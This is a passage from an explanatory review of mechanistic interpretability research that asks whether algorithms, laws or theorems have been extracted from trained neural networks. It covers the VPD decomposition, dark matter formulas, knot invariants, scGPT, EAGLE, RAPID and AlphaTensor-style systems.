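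W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the input points in direction v and writes the result in direction u. The matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

Many sets of pieces add up to the same matrix, so VPD looks for one in which each token needs as few pieces as possible. A separate network estimates the importance g of every piece at every token, from 0 to 1. Training pushes these values down while requiring the model's output to stay nearly the same when each piece is multiplied by any number between its g and 1. A piece with g = 0 can therefore be shrunk by any amount or removed, while a piece with g = 1 must stay as it is.

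The requirement covers every combination of these changes because two pieces may cancel each other out. Removing both would then change nothing, so a test that removed all the "unimportant" pieces at once would not show that the model uses them. There are far too many combinations to try, so VPD samples some at random and uses gradient ascent to search for the most damaging ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 pieces in use, with an average of 205 needed for each token. Many had a recognisable role, including some in attention that were spread over several heads. They also used their understanding of the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

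The decomposition still loses a lot. When the researchers kept only the pieces with nonzero importance, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 12% of its training. With all the pieces, it did about as well as it had after 82%. The importance estimates are also unreliable. The researchers searched for combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces that would do damage when changed. Changing a combination found after 20 steps of search moved the model's predictions by 0.83, on a scale where 0 means no change. Changing one found after 160 steps moved them by 25.3. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not withstand every such attack, but they accept that theirs doesn't withstand long ones.

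The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduced it in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* by splitting out only the pieces needed for chosen inputs and leaving the rest of the model in one large component. They extracted the part of a four-layer transformer that handles CSS, the language for styling web pages, using about 7% of the computation that a full decomposition had taken. In a 12-layer model, they removed or rewired memorised sequences with negligible side effects on other text.

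In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) report a decomposition of Qwen3-8B, a model over 100 times larger than the one VPD decomposed. They tie each piece of a weight matrix to the activation features it reads or writes, which narrows down the possible decompositions. They also train the pieces to reproduce the model's computation at that matrix. This local target makes the method easier to scale, but it is a weaker requirement than VPD's, because small errors at many matrices can add up to a large error in the model's output.

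To turn any of these decompositions into a program, someone still has to work out what each piece does, test that description and state how the pieces combine. With 205 pieces in use for each token of a four-layer model, this would be a lot of work even if the decomposition were perfect.

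## What has been extracted from networks trained on scientific and mathematical data?

Most of the networks described so far perform tasks that people already know how to do, such as adding numbers or closing brackets. When a network learns from scientific data, there may be no known rule connecting its inputs to its outputs, so extracting one could be a discovery. Researchers have used such networks to obtain a formula for dark matter, a theorem about knots and a method for ordering blood cells. The networks contributed much more to some of these results than to others.

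### Forces in a graph network

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, trained networks on simulations of four or eight interacting particles and tried to recover the force laws behind the data. They used graph networks, whose structure suits the problem. One MLP takes the properties of two particles and outputs a vector called a message. The network adds up the messages each particle receives, and a second MLP uses the total to predict the particle's acceleration.

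A physicist would add up the forces on a particle and divide by its mass, so the messages might turn out to be forces. Cranmer and colleagues give a rough argument that under certain conditions they must. Suppose the network predicts accelerations perfectly for any number of particles. The forces from two neighbours add up, and so do their messages e₁ and e₂, so the second MLP, φ, has to satisfy

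φ(e₁ + e₂) = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂)

This makes φ linear in the messages. If each message also has as many components as space has dimensions, φ can be inverted, and each message must be the true force, possibly rotated or stretched.

The researchers trained one version of the network with 100 message components and another with a bottleneck of two or three. They then took the components that varied most and measured how closely they matched a combination of the true forces, where an R² of 1 is a perfect match. In two dimensions, the results were:

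| Simulated force | Prediction error, 100 components | Prediction error, bottleneck | Match with true force, 100 components | Match with true force, bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/r | 0.077 | 0.069 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Falls as 1/r² | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.004 | 0.993 |
| Springs | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.032 | 1.000 |
| Electric charges | 49 | 50 | 0.016 | 0.947 |

The two versions predicted accelerations about equally well, but only the bottleneck version's messages were recognizable as forces. The other version's messages must have contained the same information in some form, since its second MLP calculated accelerations from them, but it wasn't apparent in their most variable components.

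To use a bottleneck, researchers must know the right number of components. Penalising the size of the messages instead, much as a sparse autoencoder penalises its activations, lets training find the number. The penalty worked for springs and both gravity-like forces, with R² values of at least 0.977, but failed completely for electric charges.

To turn messages into formulas, Cranmer and colleagues used symbolic regression, a search for a short equation that fits a set of numbers. Their software combined operations such as addition and division, kept the combinations that were accurate and simple, and varied those further. For the inverse-square force in three dimensions, it found that one message component was approximately

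(0.021Δx − 0.077Δy) m₂ / r³

where Δx and Δy are differences in position, m₂ is the other particle's mass and r is the distance. Since Δx/r depends only on direction, the strength falls as 1/r², as it should. The particle's own mass is rightly absent, because acceleration under gravity doesn't depend on it.

The trained network makes this search much easier by splitting the problem up. If a law consists of two functions with a billion candidates each, searching for both at once means considering 10¹⁸ combinations. Researchers can instead record the inputs and outputs of each part of the network and fit the two functions separately.

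The search didn't always succeed. With a different penalty on the messages, the formula for springs in three dimensions did not depend on distance. With 100 unrestricted components, the formula for the 1/r force included a switch that depended on whether Δz was positive. The successes also relied heavily on what the network was given: masses and positions as inputs, true accelerations to learn from, and a structure that assumed forces act between pairs and add up.

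### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem with no known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and cosmologists want to predict a halo's properties from its surroundings. The researchers took 215,854 halos from a simulation of the universe and connected those within about 150 million light years of each other. They trained a graph network to predict each halo's overdensity, which measures how much denser matter is there than on average.

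With the penalty on message size, only one message component carried information. Symbolic regression on that component and on the second MLP gave

overdensity = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M)

e = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rⱼ)^C₇)

where M is the halo's own mass, Mⱼ and rⱼ are the mass and distance of each neighbour, and C₁ to C₇ are constants fitted to the data. Nearby and heavy neighbours therefore count most. The formula's average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a hand-designed formula that adds up all the mass within a fixed distance. A second formula, which used speeds instead of masses, had an error of 0.120. This may be more practical because astronomers can observe speeds more directly, and halos fall faster towards heavier neighbours.

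The comparison with the hand-designed formula is less impressive than it looks. The hand-designed formula has three fitted constants, while the researchers' own has seven, and the researchers chose the hand-designed formula's cut-off distance themselves. A cosmologist who let the influence of neighbours fade gradually with distance might have closed some of the gap. The researchers call the form of their formula new, but they left the physical meaning of its less obvious parts to a later study.

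In a better test, the researchers hid the densest fifth of the halos during training. They repeated the whole procedure on the rest and got the same formula with different constants. The network's error rose from 0.0634 on the training halos to 0.142 on the hidden ones, while the formula's rose only from 0.0811 to 0.0892.

The formula therefore reproduces the network imperfectly. It misses some of what the network learned about halos like those in its training data, and it gives different predictions for dense ones. These differences are a flaw in an explanation of the network, but they help in predicting dark matter because the simple formula left out whatever made the network extrapolate badly. The test used a single simulation, so it provides little evidence of how well the formula describes real halos.

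### The slope of a knot

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space. Mathematicians study knots through invariants, quantities that stay the same when the loop is bent without being cut. Some invariants come from algebra, such as the signature, which is a whole number. Others come from geometry. The space around most of the knots that mathematicians study as building blocks has a natural curved geometry, called hyperbolic, with measurements such as volume.

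Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected an undiscovered relationship between the geometric and algebraic invariants of knots. They trained a network to predict the signature, an algebraic invariant, from a list of geometric invariants, about a dozen according to *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022). The predictions were accurate enough to suggest that a relationship existed. They then used gradient saliency, which calculates the derivative of the network's output with respect to each input, to see which inputs affected the predictions most.

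Three quantities stood out, all describing a tube around the knot. The tube's surface can be cut and flattened into a parallelogram. One side, λ, runs along the knot, and the other, μ, runs once around the tube. If we draw the parallelogram in the complex plane with λ along the real axis, the three quantities are λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ. A second network given only these three quantities was nearly as accurate as the first.

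The mathematicians on the team then looked for a simpler way to combine them. They defined the natural slope,

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ Re(μ) / |μ|²

which measures how far the parallelogram is from a rectangle. The slope turned out to be close to twice the signature. For example, one knot with 12 crossings has λ = 27.72 and μ = −1.28 + 0.51i, which gives a slope of −18.6. Its signature is −8, so twice the signature is −16.

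Their first conjecture was that the gap between slope and twice the signature is at most a constant times the knot's volume, plus another constant. Several large datasets supported it, but it was false. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021) explain why in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*. Adding q full twists to three strands that run in the same direction in a suitable knot lowers the slope by about 9q and twice the signature by about 8q. The gap therefore grows with the number of twists, while the volume stays below a fixed limit.

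The theorem they eventually proved adds another geometric invariant, which had also scored fairly high in the saliency analysis:

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

The injectivity radius is small when the space around the knot contains a very short loop that can't shrink to a point, and twisting the strands creates such a loop. The constant c is the same for every hyperbolic knot. The examples show it must be at least 0.234, and the researchers suggest 0.3 may be enough.

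The proof didn't use the network. A known theorem lets mathematicians calculate a knot's signature from any surface whose edge is the knot. Davies and colleagues divided the space around the knot into a limited number of tetrahedra and used them to build a simple enough surface whose edge follows the natural slope. The result also gives a lower limit on the complexity of surfaces that the knot can bound in four dimensions, apparently the first such limit from hyperbolic geometry.

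In this case, the network provided a short list of variables to look at and evidence that a relationship existed. The researchers didn't study its weights or activations, so they don't know how it calculated signatures. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls the second network's accuracy "undoubtedly decisive evidence" that information about the signature is concentrated in the three quantities. That seems right for typical knots in the datasets, but the twisted knots that refuted the first conjecture show that a pattern can hold throughout large datasets and fail elsewhere.

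### A formula from graphs of permutations

The second case in the same Nature paper by Davies and colleagues came closer to producing a procedure. Mathematicians study irreducible representations using Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, one for each pair of permutations. Each pair also has a graph, called its Bruhat interval, whose points are the permutations between the two in a certain order. Mathematicians had conjectured for 40 years that the polynomial could be calculated from the graph alone, without knowing which permutation each point represents. But nobody knew how, and the graphs for interesting cases are too large to study by eye.

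A network learned to predict the polynomials with reasonable accuracy from the graphs, in which each connection stands for a swap of two items. The researchers used attribution to find the parts of each graph that mattered most to the network's predictions. In those parts, swaps involving the first or last position were more common than expected, although the network had never received labels for the kinds of swap.

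This led the mathematicians to divide each graph into two parts, one shaped like a cube in several dimensions and the other like a graph for permutations of one fewer item. They proved a formula that calculates the polynomial from the two parts, but only for a particular division that depends on the labels, so the proof doesn't settle the old conjecture. They conjectured that the formula holds for every division of this kind, which would settle the old conjecture. A computer check confirmed the new conjecture for all roughly three million graphs for permutations of up to seven items, and for more than 130,000 graphs for eight or nine.

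The formula is a procedure that people can state and run without the network. The network may use a different procedure, since the mathematicians worked out the formula from a clue about which connections mattered and never tested whether the network divides graphs this way.

### Ordering blood cells with scGPT's weights

Kendiukhov (2026) claims that *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* presents, to the author's knowledge, the first competitive and biologically useful algorithm extracted from a foundation model through mechanistic interpretability. A foundation model is a large model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The one studied here, scGPT, is a transformer trained on measurements of how active each gene is in individual cells.

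The algorithm concerns blood development, in which stem cells gradually turn into red cells, white cells and other types. It has three stages:

1. **Export.** Kendiukhov takes a matrix from each of scGPT's attention heads and averages these over the early, middle and late layers. A cell's gene activity is a list x of 1,200 numbers. Multiplying it by the differences between the averaged matrices gives 2,400 numbers, x(A_early − A_mid) and x(A_mid − A_late). The idea is that changes between layers may reflect a cell's development. This stage involves no training.
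2. **Adaptor.** A small trained map reduces the 2,400 numbers to ten. Training adjusts it so that the distance between two cells matches the number of developmental steps between their types, according to an ontology, a classification that experts have already drawn up.
3. **Readout.** Separate small models use the ten numbers for particular tasks, such as telling two types of white cell apart.

Kendiukhov describes the exported matrices as the heads' value weights and gives their size as 1,200 by 1,200. But scGPT's embeddings have 512 dimensions, and the paper doesn't explain how weights of that size become gene-by-gene matrices, which anyone trying to repeat the work would need to know.

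The main test was to put cells from new donors in developmental order and compare that order with the depth of their cell types in the ontology. Some methods produce the right order in reverse, so the comparison ignored direction. The average correlation was 0.439, compared with 0.331 for Palantir, the best of the established methods.

Results on classification were mixed. The extracted algorithm was the best at distinguishing two kinds of T cell and at separating monocytes from macrophages. Palantir and other established methods did better on some measures of identifying a cell's branch or stage of development. On one of these measures, a simple classifier that used the raw gene activity did best of all. Raw gene activity also did slightly better for discovering the branches without labels.

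### How much comes from the adaptor?

The adaptor learns from distances in the ontology, and the main test scores cells by their depth in the same ontology. The test donors were new, so the algorithm couldn't simply memorise the answers. But methods such as Palantir don't train on those distances, so the extracted algorithm had extra information about what the test measures.

Kendiukhov also tried three adaptors on the same exported matrices, and their scores differed widely:

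| Method | Average correlation, ignoring direction |
|---|---|
| Exported matrices, adaptor trained on individual cells | 0.439 |
| Exported matrices, hybrid adaptor | 0.364 |
| Palantir | 0.331 |
| Raw gene activity | 0.266 |
| Exported matrices, adaptor trained on averages of similar cells | 0.235 |

With the adaptor trained on averages, the exported matrices scored lower than every established method in the comparison. The best adaptor was trained on 6,925 individual cells and also learned to classify their developmental stage, so it had more data and more labels. The difference between the two scores, 0.235 and 0.439, must come from the adaptor, because nothing else changed. When scoring takes direction into account, all three adaptors beat the established methods, whose averages were near zero or negative, but the adaptors could have learned the direction from the ontology.

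There is also a mathematical reason to doubt scGPT's contribution. The first two stages, as Kendiukhov writes them, are both linear, so together they form a single linear map from 1,200 gene values to ten numbers. An adaptor trained directly on gene activity could represent any such map, so the exported matrices can help only by making training more likely to find a good one.

They may well do that, and one could test it by training the same adaptor, with the same labels, on raw gene activity and on random matrices. Kendiukhov reports neither test. In the nearest comparison, Kendiukhov trained small networks directly on gene activity for the classification tasks. The better of these networks identified a cell's stage with an average accuracy of 0.504, versus 0.468 for the extracted algorithm, but it was worse at distinguishing the T cells. These networks didn't learn from distances in the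 ontology, and the comparison didn't include developmental ordering.

Kendiukhov found that one of scGPT's 96 attention heads did about as well as the averaged matrices on all eight classification measures. A simplified version of that head's matrix contained four main factors, whose genes matched known groups such as those active in B cells or macrophages. But using only these four factors cut the accuracy of identifying a cell's branch from 0.820 to 0.572.

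These results don't show that scGPT itself orders cells in this way. When Kendiukhov shifted the ten numbers for stem cells in one direction, the cells came to resemble myeloid cells (a family of white blood cells), as expected. But the adaptor produces those numbers, and nobody changed scGPT's own activations to see whether its predictions depended on them. The statistics also look more certain than they are, because the 88 test splits reused the same 15 donors. In this single-author preprint, the algorithm orders blood cells well, but how much of that ability came from scGPT remains unknown.

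### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Extraction can't recover a law that the network doesn't contain. In the orbit experiment described at the start, the transformer had 109 million parameters and predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. When Vafa and colleagues applied symbolic regression to the forces it produced after fine-tuning, they got five different formulas for five samples of solar systems, such as

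force ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so symbolic regression did not cause the failure.

Vafa and colleagues also used a broader test called an inductive bias probe, which examines how a network generalises rather than reading its activations as an ordinary probe does. They created 100 small tasks whose answers depended only on the masses, relative positions and velocities, and fine-tuned the transformer on each one. If the transformer represented orbits in those terms, it should have generalised similarly to a model given those quantities. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for very similar ones.

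The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, which the comparison model received directly. The transformer received only positions, which contain little information about that mass because a planet's orbit depends very little on its own mass and the simulations left out the pull of planets on one another. This could explain some of the strange formulas. It explains the poor results in our own solar system less convincingly, because there the researchers gave the transformer 1% of the true forces, which should have helped to reveal how strongly the sun pulls each planet.

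A further experiment suggests why a model can predict well without recovering the underlying state. In Othello, a board game, many different positions allow the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues trained models to predict moves and then fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained errors but still allowed the same next moves as the real board. Predicting legal moves does not require distinguishing between such boards.

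Cranmer and colleagues' networks differed from the transformer partly in what they were given. They learned accelerations from known masses and had separate parts for pairwise interactions and their total effect, whereas the transformer had only a long list of positions. Vafa and colleagues point to a 2023 study by Lemos and others, who recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a graph network trained on orbits, but only after building Newton's laws of motion into the network. *From Kepler to Newton* likewise uses inductive biases, the assumptions that a network's design and training favour, to explain what transformers learn about orbits.

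### Should training encourage mechanisms?

Posner and colleagues conclude from results like these that training itself must encourage explanatory structure. They argue that ordinary training rewards only accurate predictions and does not constrain how a network organises what it learns, so researchers have to look for an explanation in whatever structure the network happened to form.

Posner and colleagues call their proposal mechanistic world models. A world model predicts how an environment will change. A mechanistic one would do so with a library of reusable mechanisms, each combining some entities with the process that changes them. In new situations, the model would combine or adapt mechanisms it already had. They think of explanation as finding the smallest set of mechanisms that accounts for the largest set of observations. They offer this as a blueprint, and draw on the economist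 Herbert Simon's observation that many complex systems consist of parts with strong internal interactions and only weak interactions with each other, since a model with the same structure would be easier to describe.

Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find features for known binding sites and structural motifs in models trained on proteins. In models of single cells, though, Posner and colleagues cite evidence that attention reflects which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control others. Kendiukhov cites a study that found over 107,000 interpretable features in scGPT and a similar model, but only 6.2% of transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on and off) showed responses specific to the genes they regulate. So these models can contain many recognisable concepts but very little of the causal mechanism of gene regulation.

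The graph network experiment is the best evidence that training differently can help, because it compared networks that predicted equally well. Limiting the size of the messages made forces readable where they hadn't been. Extraction has also worked on ordinary networks. Small transformers learned to add by combining angles without any special encouragement beyond weight decay. The network that predicted knot signatures had no built-in concept of slope, but its gradients could still be used to identify the right variables. In 2025, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire found that the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, formed a shape corresponding to the evolutionary tree of life.

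Building in structure also has a drawback, because researchers have to choose the structure before they know the answer. Lemos and others could recover the law of gravitation partly because they already had the laws of motion. If researchers choose the wrong structure, a network may fit the data with mechanisms that don't exist, and these could be easier to understand than the real, more complicated ones, and so more persuasive.

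Cranmer and colleagues' work on dark matter suggests a compromise in which researchers assume some of the structure and learn the rest from data. They assumed that halos influence one another in pairs and that these influences add up, and they penalised large messages. Training then determined how many quantities the messages represented, and symbolic regression afterwards determined how influence changed with distance.

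## Has any network yielded an algorithm that humans did not know?

Researchers have probably recovered a few procedures that nobody had written down, but none has clearly proved more useful than existing methods. The Pizza algorithm is the best-documented new procedure. The strongest candidate for a useful one is RAPID, a numerical method developed from the computations of a trained transformer. *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner* (Lutz, Haris and colleagues, 2026) presents the method.

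### Four tests

The claim that a network yielded a new algorithm combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The procedure came from the network's internals. The weights, activations or gradients must have supplied at least part of it.
2. People can state the procedure and run it without the network.
3. It was absent from the earlier literature. The researchers' own surprise isn't enough to show this.
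4. It explains something outside the network, or works better than known methods.

Seven of the best-known candidates do as follows:

| Candidate | From the internals? | Runs without the network? | Absent from earlier literature? | Explains something or works better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza algorithm, which does clock arithmetic by averaging two points on a circle | Yes | Yes | Apparently | Explains some small networks, but is a poor way to add |
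| Pudding and convexity algorithms, which add up absolute values | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Pudding needs fewer neurons than the standard method |
| Sokoban planner, which extends routes from boxes and targets | Yes | Partly | Partly | Explains one family of networks, but doesn't guarantee short routes |
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | Yes | No | Unclear | Possibly helped four grandmasters |
| Formula for the density of matter around a dark matter halo | Yes | Yes | Apparently | Beat a hand-designed formula in one simulation |
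| Theorem linking a knot's slope to its signature | Partly | Yes, as a theorem | Yes | Yes |
| Method for ordering blood cells, from scGPT | Partly | Yes, but not as readable steps | Partly | Ordered cells best, perhaps because of its extra training labels |

Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm "previously undescribed", which seems right even though it relies on a textbook trigonometric identity. Later papers dispute how networks use the algorithm but still credit it to Zhong and colleagues. McCracken and colleagues treat Pizza as one way to carry out a more general method, and compare this to implementing breadth-first search with either a linked list or a queue. On their view, Pizza is a new implementation of an approximate version of a very old theorem.

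Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that neurons in Clock networks also respond most strongly when the two inputs are close together, a pattern that Zhong and colleagues had linked to Pizza. If networks of both kinds use the same method, Pizza is more common than its discoverers thought, but that would not mean people knew it before it was found in networks. These studies, like *Modular addition without black-boxes*, use Pizza to explain networks. Nobody needs it for arithmetic, because it is quicker to add the two numbers and subtract the modulus if the sum is too large, and this always works.

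The case that the L1-norm procedures were new to humans is weaker. Liao and colleagues say only that they hadn't expected two of the three, although an online summary of their work calls those two "entirely new". The pudding algorithm uses the identity |x| = 2 max(x, 0) − x, which is easy to check with a positive and a negative number.

The Sokoban planner also resembles a method for routing wires that C. Y. Lee published in 1961. Lee's method numbers the squares of a grid outward from the start until it reaches the goal, and it guarantees a shortest route. The network adds a preference for straight lines and a way to weaken blocked routes. This combination may be new, but a programmer who wanted to find routes would still choose Lee's method.

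People can read only a less accurate version of what Kendiukhov extracted from scGPT. The matrices he exported take up 17.5 megabytes, or 5.9 if one attention head replaces the averages. He also pruned them to 0.12 megabytes, with 16 factors of 60 input and 60 output genes each. A biologist could inspect those factors, but the pruned version was only about as accurate as the established methods.

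### Algorithms, laws, relations and strategies

Some of these candidates aren't algorithms. The dark matter formula, for example, is a proposed law, or at least an empirical regularity. One can often prove an algorithm correct, but only measurements can show whether this formula holds in the real universe.

The knot theorem states a relation that limits how far twice the signature can be from the slope, but it doesn't give a way to calculate one from the other. For the knot with a slope of −18.6, half the slope is −9.3, but the signature is −8. AlphaZero's concepts are closer to strategies, which help a player choose between moves but don't determine which one to play.

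The study that led to the knot theorem also produced a formula for Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, which is closer to a new algorithm than the theorem is. However, the mathematicians devised its steps themselves, with only a clue from the network. They could already calculate these polynomials by other means, so the formula matters mostly because it helps them understand an old conjecture.

### Numerical methods from inside networks

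Work in numerical computing has come closest to passing all four tests. Attention consists largely of matrix multiplications, so researchers can write a simple enough transformer directly as a formula. Most of the formulas found so far were already known.

An early attempt, *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues, 2020), trained recurrent networks to act as optimisers, the rules that adjust a network's weights during training. On four small tasks, the networks did better than carefully tuned versions of three standard optimisers. The networks had learned several standard techniques, such as momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next one.

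The networks also took smaller steps after large gradients. Standard optimisers do this by keeping a record of squared gradients. In the networks, large gradients instead pushed the hidden state into a region where the same gradient produces a smaller update. This seems to be a new way to get a known effect. But the researchers did not know how the mechanisms fitted together as a whole, and they didn't build a standalone optimiser from them.

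Later studies of transformers also found methods that humans already knew. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) reports that transformers fitting a line to data improve from layer to layer at the same rate as an iterative version of Newton's method. In *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026), researchers trained a transformer to imitate gradient descent, then trained it on the correct answers. It learned a faster method than gradient descent, approximately the Heavy-Ball method that Boris Polyak published in 1964.

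Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, make a stronger claim. They trained transformers on regression problems in which the amount of noise varied from one problem to the next. When data are noisy, it helps to shrink the estimated weights towards zero. In a simplified case, the right factor is n/(n + σ²), where n is the number of examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. The transformer isn't told σ², but its layers can include this step:

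y ← (1 + ωλ)y

Here λ is the sum of the squared y values and ω is a learned constant. If ω is negative, larger y values lead to more shrinking. Noise makes y values larger on average, so the step adjusts for noise without estimating it separately.

Vladymyrov and colleagues call the whole method "a novel approach", and it matched or beat many of the alternatives they tried. Statisticians have used the data to decide how much to shrink an estimate since at least the James–Stein estimator of 1961, so the novelty is in combining such shrinkage with momentum and gradient descent. The method depends on constants from training, which makes it harder to reuse on other problems.

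### EAGLE and its ancestors

Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) recovered a method only a few lines long in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*. They split a matrix into four blocks, with A and C on top and B and D below, and trained a transformer without MLPs to fill in D. If A is invertible and the full matrix has the same rank as A, then D = BA⁻¹C. Calculating an inverse can be slow, so numerical programs often approximate the answer in repeated steps.

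To find the transformer's steps, the researchers simplified its weights and checked that it still worked. They could cut eight attention heads per layer to one with little effect. The remaining weight products were almost diagonal, so three numbers were enough to describe a layer. In the basic version, each layer makes these changes, all calculated from the old values:

A ← A − ηρAAᵀA

B ← B − ηρBAᵀA

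C ← C − γρAAᵀC

D ← D − γρBAᵀC

Here ρ = 1/‖A‖², where ‖A‖ is A's largest singular value (the most A can stretch a vector), and η and γ are constants. D starts at zero.

The method works because these changes shrink C without changing D − BA⁻¹C. When C is close to zero, D is therefore close to minus the original BA⁻¹C, and changing the sign of D gives the missing block. For example, if A = 2, B = 3 and C = 4, the answer is 6. With γ = 1, one step takes C to 0 and D to −6.

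For larger matrices, C shrinks slowly if A stretches some directions much more than others. The change to A reduces this difference. For example, with η = ½, singular values of 1 and 0.5 become 0.5 and about 0.44, so their ratio falls from 2 to about 1.14.

Lutz and colleagues named this method EAGLE. It reproduced the transformer's activations at every layer almost exactly, which is strong evidence that they read the network correctly. Transformers with narrower attention, or with their data split between several machines, learned the same core update. The paper gives η ≈ 1, but with η set to exactly 1 and the exact norm, the first step would reduce A's largest singular value to zero and lose information.

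EAGLE is only partly new. The researchers note that it is closely related to the Newton–Schulz method for inverting matrices, which dates from 1933. In 2023, von Oswald and others found the same update in transformers for the case where a single number is missing, and called it GD++. EAGLE extends the update to whole blocks of missing numbers and to data spread across machines. The researchers prove that, when data are spread this way, EAGLE can require less communication than standard methods if the machines' data are diverse enough.

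### RAPID

RAPID came from an overlapping team, which trained a transformer with softmax attention to solve systems of equations, Xw = y, and tracked how the matrix XXᵀ changed across its layers. The matrix became better conditioned, meaning the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value fell. A high ratio slows many solvers, including conjugate gradient, a standard method for large systems. Engineers therefore often transform a system first to lower the ratio, a step called preconditioning.

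The team turned what they saw into a preconditioner with no learned parts. It repeatedly mixes the matrix's coordinates at random and makes sparse local corrections, and one can stop it at any time and use the result. With this preconditioner, conjugate gradient needed fewer iterations to reach a given accuracy in tests on synthetic and real problems.

On the researchers' account, RAPID passes all four tests, but the evidence for each has a weak point. They developed the algorithm from a step they found in the network, so some of the design is theirs. Random mixing is already common in numerical linear algebra, so a specialist would need to check whether the particular corrections are new. Their proof that RAPID reaches any chosen ratio covers an idealised version that mixes with perfectly random rotations. Fewer iterations don't guarantee a faster solution, because preconditioning also takes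 time. RAPID has no outside users, but it is too recent for that to mean much.

### Why is the list so short?

One explanation is that researchers choose tasks whose answers they know, which makes sense when they want to test an extraction method. *Weights to Code* (2026), for example, describes a transformer designed for conversion into Python. The extracted programs got perfect scores on most of the tasks, but people could already have written programs for those tasks. A familiar task can still yield an unfamiliar procedure, as modular addition did. But the dark matter formula and the knot theorem came from researchers who started with open questions, which suggests that the choice of task matters a great deal.

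Large models may also rely so heavily on overlapping heuristics that they contain few neat algorithms to find. This would explain why nearly all the candidates come from small networks trained for a single task. However, small networks are also much easier to interpret, so the same pattern would appear even if large models contained many undiscovered algorithms.

Researchers might overlook a new method because they recognise only structure they can name. Maheswaranathan and colleagues identified tricks in their learned optimisers partly by comparing plots of the optimisers' behaviour with plots for known methods, an approach that works less well for a trick with no known counterpart. Many of the modular addition networks that Zhong and colleagues trained didn't form circles, and the researchers didn't explain those networks' algorithms. Researchers also couldn't interpret some of the Sokoban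 network's channels. Erasing the memory of those channels and others outside the planning group did fairly little damage, so any method they missed there is probably less important than the one they found.

Finally, few teams have looked for new algorithms. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers extracted simple state machines from recurrent networks as early as the 1990s, but they say that concern about AI safety motivates many of today's studies. Someone looking for deception in a chatbot has little reason to look for better ways to solve equations. The team behind EAGLE and RAPID did look for them and found two candidates in about a year.

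It's hard to estimate how often such attempts succeed, because failures rarely get published. Kendiukhov is an exception, reporting an automated search that rejected dozens of hypotheses about scGPT before one passed. One AI system proposed and tested the hypotheses, and another reviewed them. The hypothesis that passed later held up on two new datasets but failed on a third, a small set of lung cells.

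The choice of tasks and the lack of effort are the best-supported explanations, since researchers who changed both got results. There isn't yet enough evidence to say how much large models' heuristics or people's blind spots contribute.

### Algorithms that came out as answers

AI systems have had more success when researchers asked them to output an algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor and AlphaDev as agents that discovered novel algorithms.

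AlphaTensor (2022), a DeepMind system based on AlphaZero, searched for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications of individual numbers. DeepMind turned the search into a game and trained the system to play it. The school method needs 64 multiplications for two 4 × 4 matrices. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the 4 × 4 case. AlphaTensor found a method with 47 for arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1.

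AlphaDev (2023) built short sorting routines one processor instruction at a time and was rewarded for correctness and speed. Its routines were added to a widely used C++ library, so programmers run them without knowing anything about the network. No procedure recovered from a network's internals has comparable evidence of use.

AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to propose changes to a program, runs the results, and keeps the best for further changes. It found a record method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Shmuel Winograd's 1968 method also uses 48, but it assumes that xy = yx. Matrices generally don't satisfy this, so unlike AlphaEvolve's method, Winograd's can't be used on large matrices by treating their blocks as entries.

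All three systems pass the tests for novelty and usefulness more clearly than anything in the table except the knot theorem. They don't pass the test about internals, because the networks guided the search and the researchers could read off its result without looking inside them.

Language models can also write mathematical proofs, some of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A Lean proof shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to check that the statement expresses the intended theorem and that nobody had proved the theorem before.

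### Is there still a reason to look inside?

The case against looking inside a network is that if a system can write down an algorithm, people can test it, prove it correct and use it, however the system found it. Reading the internals adds work, and researchers may misdescribe what the network does. A language model can also explain its result in words, which AlphaTensor couldn't. For someone who only wants a faster sorting routine, it's probably better to ask a system for one and test it.

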